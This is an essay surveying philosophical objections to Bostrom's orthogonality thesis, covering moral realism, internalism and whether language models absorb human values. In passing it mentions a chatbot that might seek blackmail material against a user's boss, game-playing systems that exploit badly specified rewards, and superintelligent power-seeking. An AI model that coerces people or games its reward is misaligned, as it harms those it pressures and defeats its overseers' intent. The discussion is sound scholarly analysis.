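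### Moral truths that motivate

Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. He says that his thesis could survive this, because an agent might be excellent at planning but lack some faculty that it needs to understand those facts. A critic can argue that this would rule out much of the range of possible agents:

1. Moral truths exist, and they motivate anyone who understands them.
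2. Human behaviour depends so much on these truths that nobody can predict it well without understanding them.
3. A machine whose goals affect people must predict their behaviour to achieve those goals.
4. So a machine that is good at achieving such goals will understand moral truths and have some motive to act on them.

If this is right, a machine could still count sand without caring about anyone, but a superintelligent machine could not plan to turn people into paperclips without acquiring a motive not to do so.

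The claim that prediction requires moral understanding is doubtful. A historian can explain why villagers burned a woman as a witch without believing in witches, and a machine could likewise learn what people think is wrong without accepting that it is wrong. A machine might be so powerful that it didn't need to predict how people would resist. Even if it had a moral motive, its other motives might be stronger.

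Häggström concedes that his defence would mostly fail if there were an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and learning it compelled the agent to follow it. He doubts that all three conditions hold. He also points out that a moral machine might not be safe for us. If total pleasure were all that mattered morally, the machine might replace human beings with something that could feel more of it.

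Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that motivational internalism gives no reassurance either. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. But internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, a strict internalist will conclude only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

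Dung's reply works against internalists who rely on a definition. Reid, following Price, claimed instead that nobody can have the idea of their own good without desiring that good. Someone who said the same about moral truths would think that a machine indifferent to them had failed to understand something. Bostrom could agree, as long as this failure didn't make the machine worse at planning.

Recent writers have also kept moral ability separate from general intelligence. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt objective values whatever its designers want. This contradicts Bostrom only if every highly intelligent machine is a genuine moral agent. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes that an AI has ethics of its own only if it can derive moral principles, intends to act on them, and can revise them. Lu treats these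 as separate abilities, so a machine could presumably derive moral principles without intending to act on them.

### What is possible and what is likely

Even if Bostrom is right, it doesn't follow that real AI systems are likely to have bizarre or harmful goals. He says in a note that his thesis concerns logical possibility, and that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong thinks designers can learn little more from the thesis than that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

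*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend a modest claim about which machines are possible but then rely on a stronger claim about which ones we are likely to build, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more careful, saying that training a capable means-ends reasoner "doesn't guarantee" that it will have any particular final goal. It concludes that before releasing such a system we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power.

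Intelligence and good values may develop together. Dung discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, an intelligent machine without moral abilities might be possible but hard to produce. Dung answers that a machine could have moral abilities without moral goals. For example, it could give excellent ethical advice and not care about it.

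Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and says that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and Heylighen thinks they absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. He says that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh.

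Even if Heylighen is right about language models, that wouldn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which is about all possible minds. But he also argues that a machine with a single overriding goal couldn't be very intelligent. A chess player with about 30 moves to choose from on each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe, and real life is far more complicated than chess. Heylighen thinks people manage because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant, and that a machine with one goal would have too many possibilities to consider.

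This shows that an intelligent machine needs some way of ignoring what doesn't matter, but not that it needs human values to do so, since chess programs narrow their search well without them. Heylighen also accepts that a chatbot trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and that developers must add safeguards against this. So absorbing human values from text is not enough to make a model behave well.

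Dung finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as possible. Developers can choose almost any reward, and systems have become very good at earning rewards that their developers specified badly. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. If the reward determines the system's goal, as Dung suggests, then skill and goals vary independently in these cases. But these are narrow skills, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever its reward.
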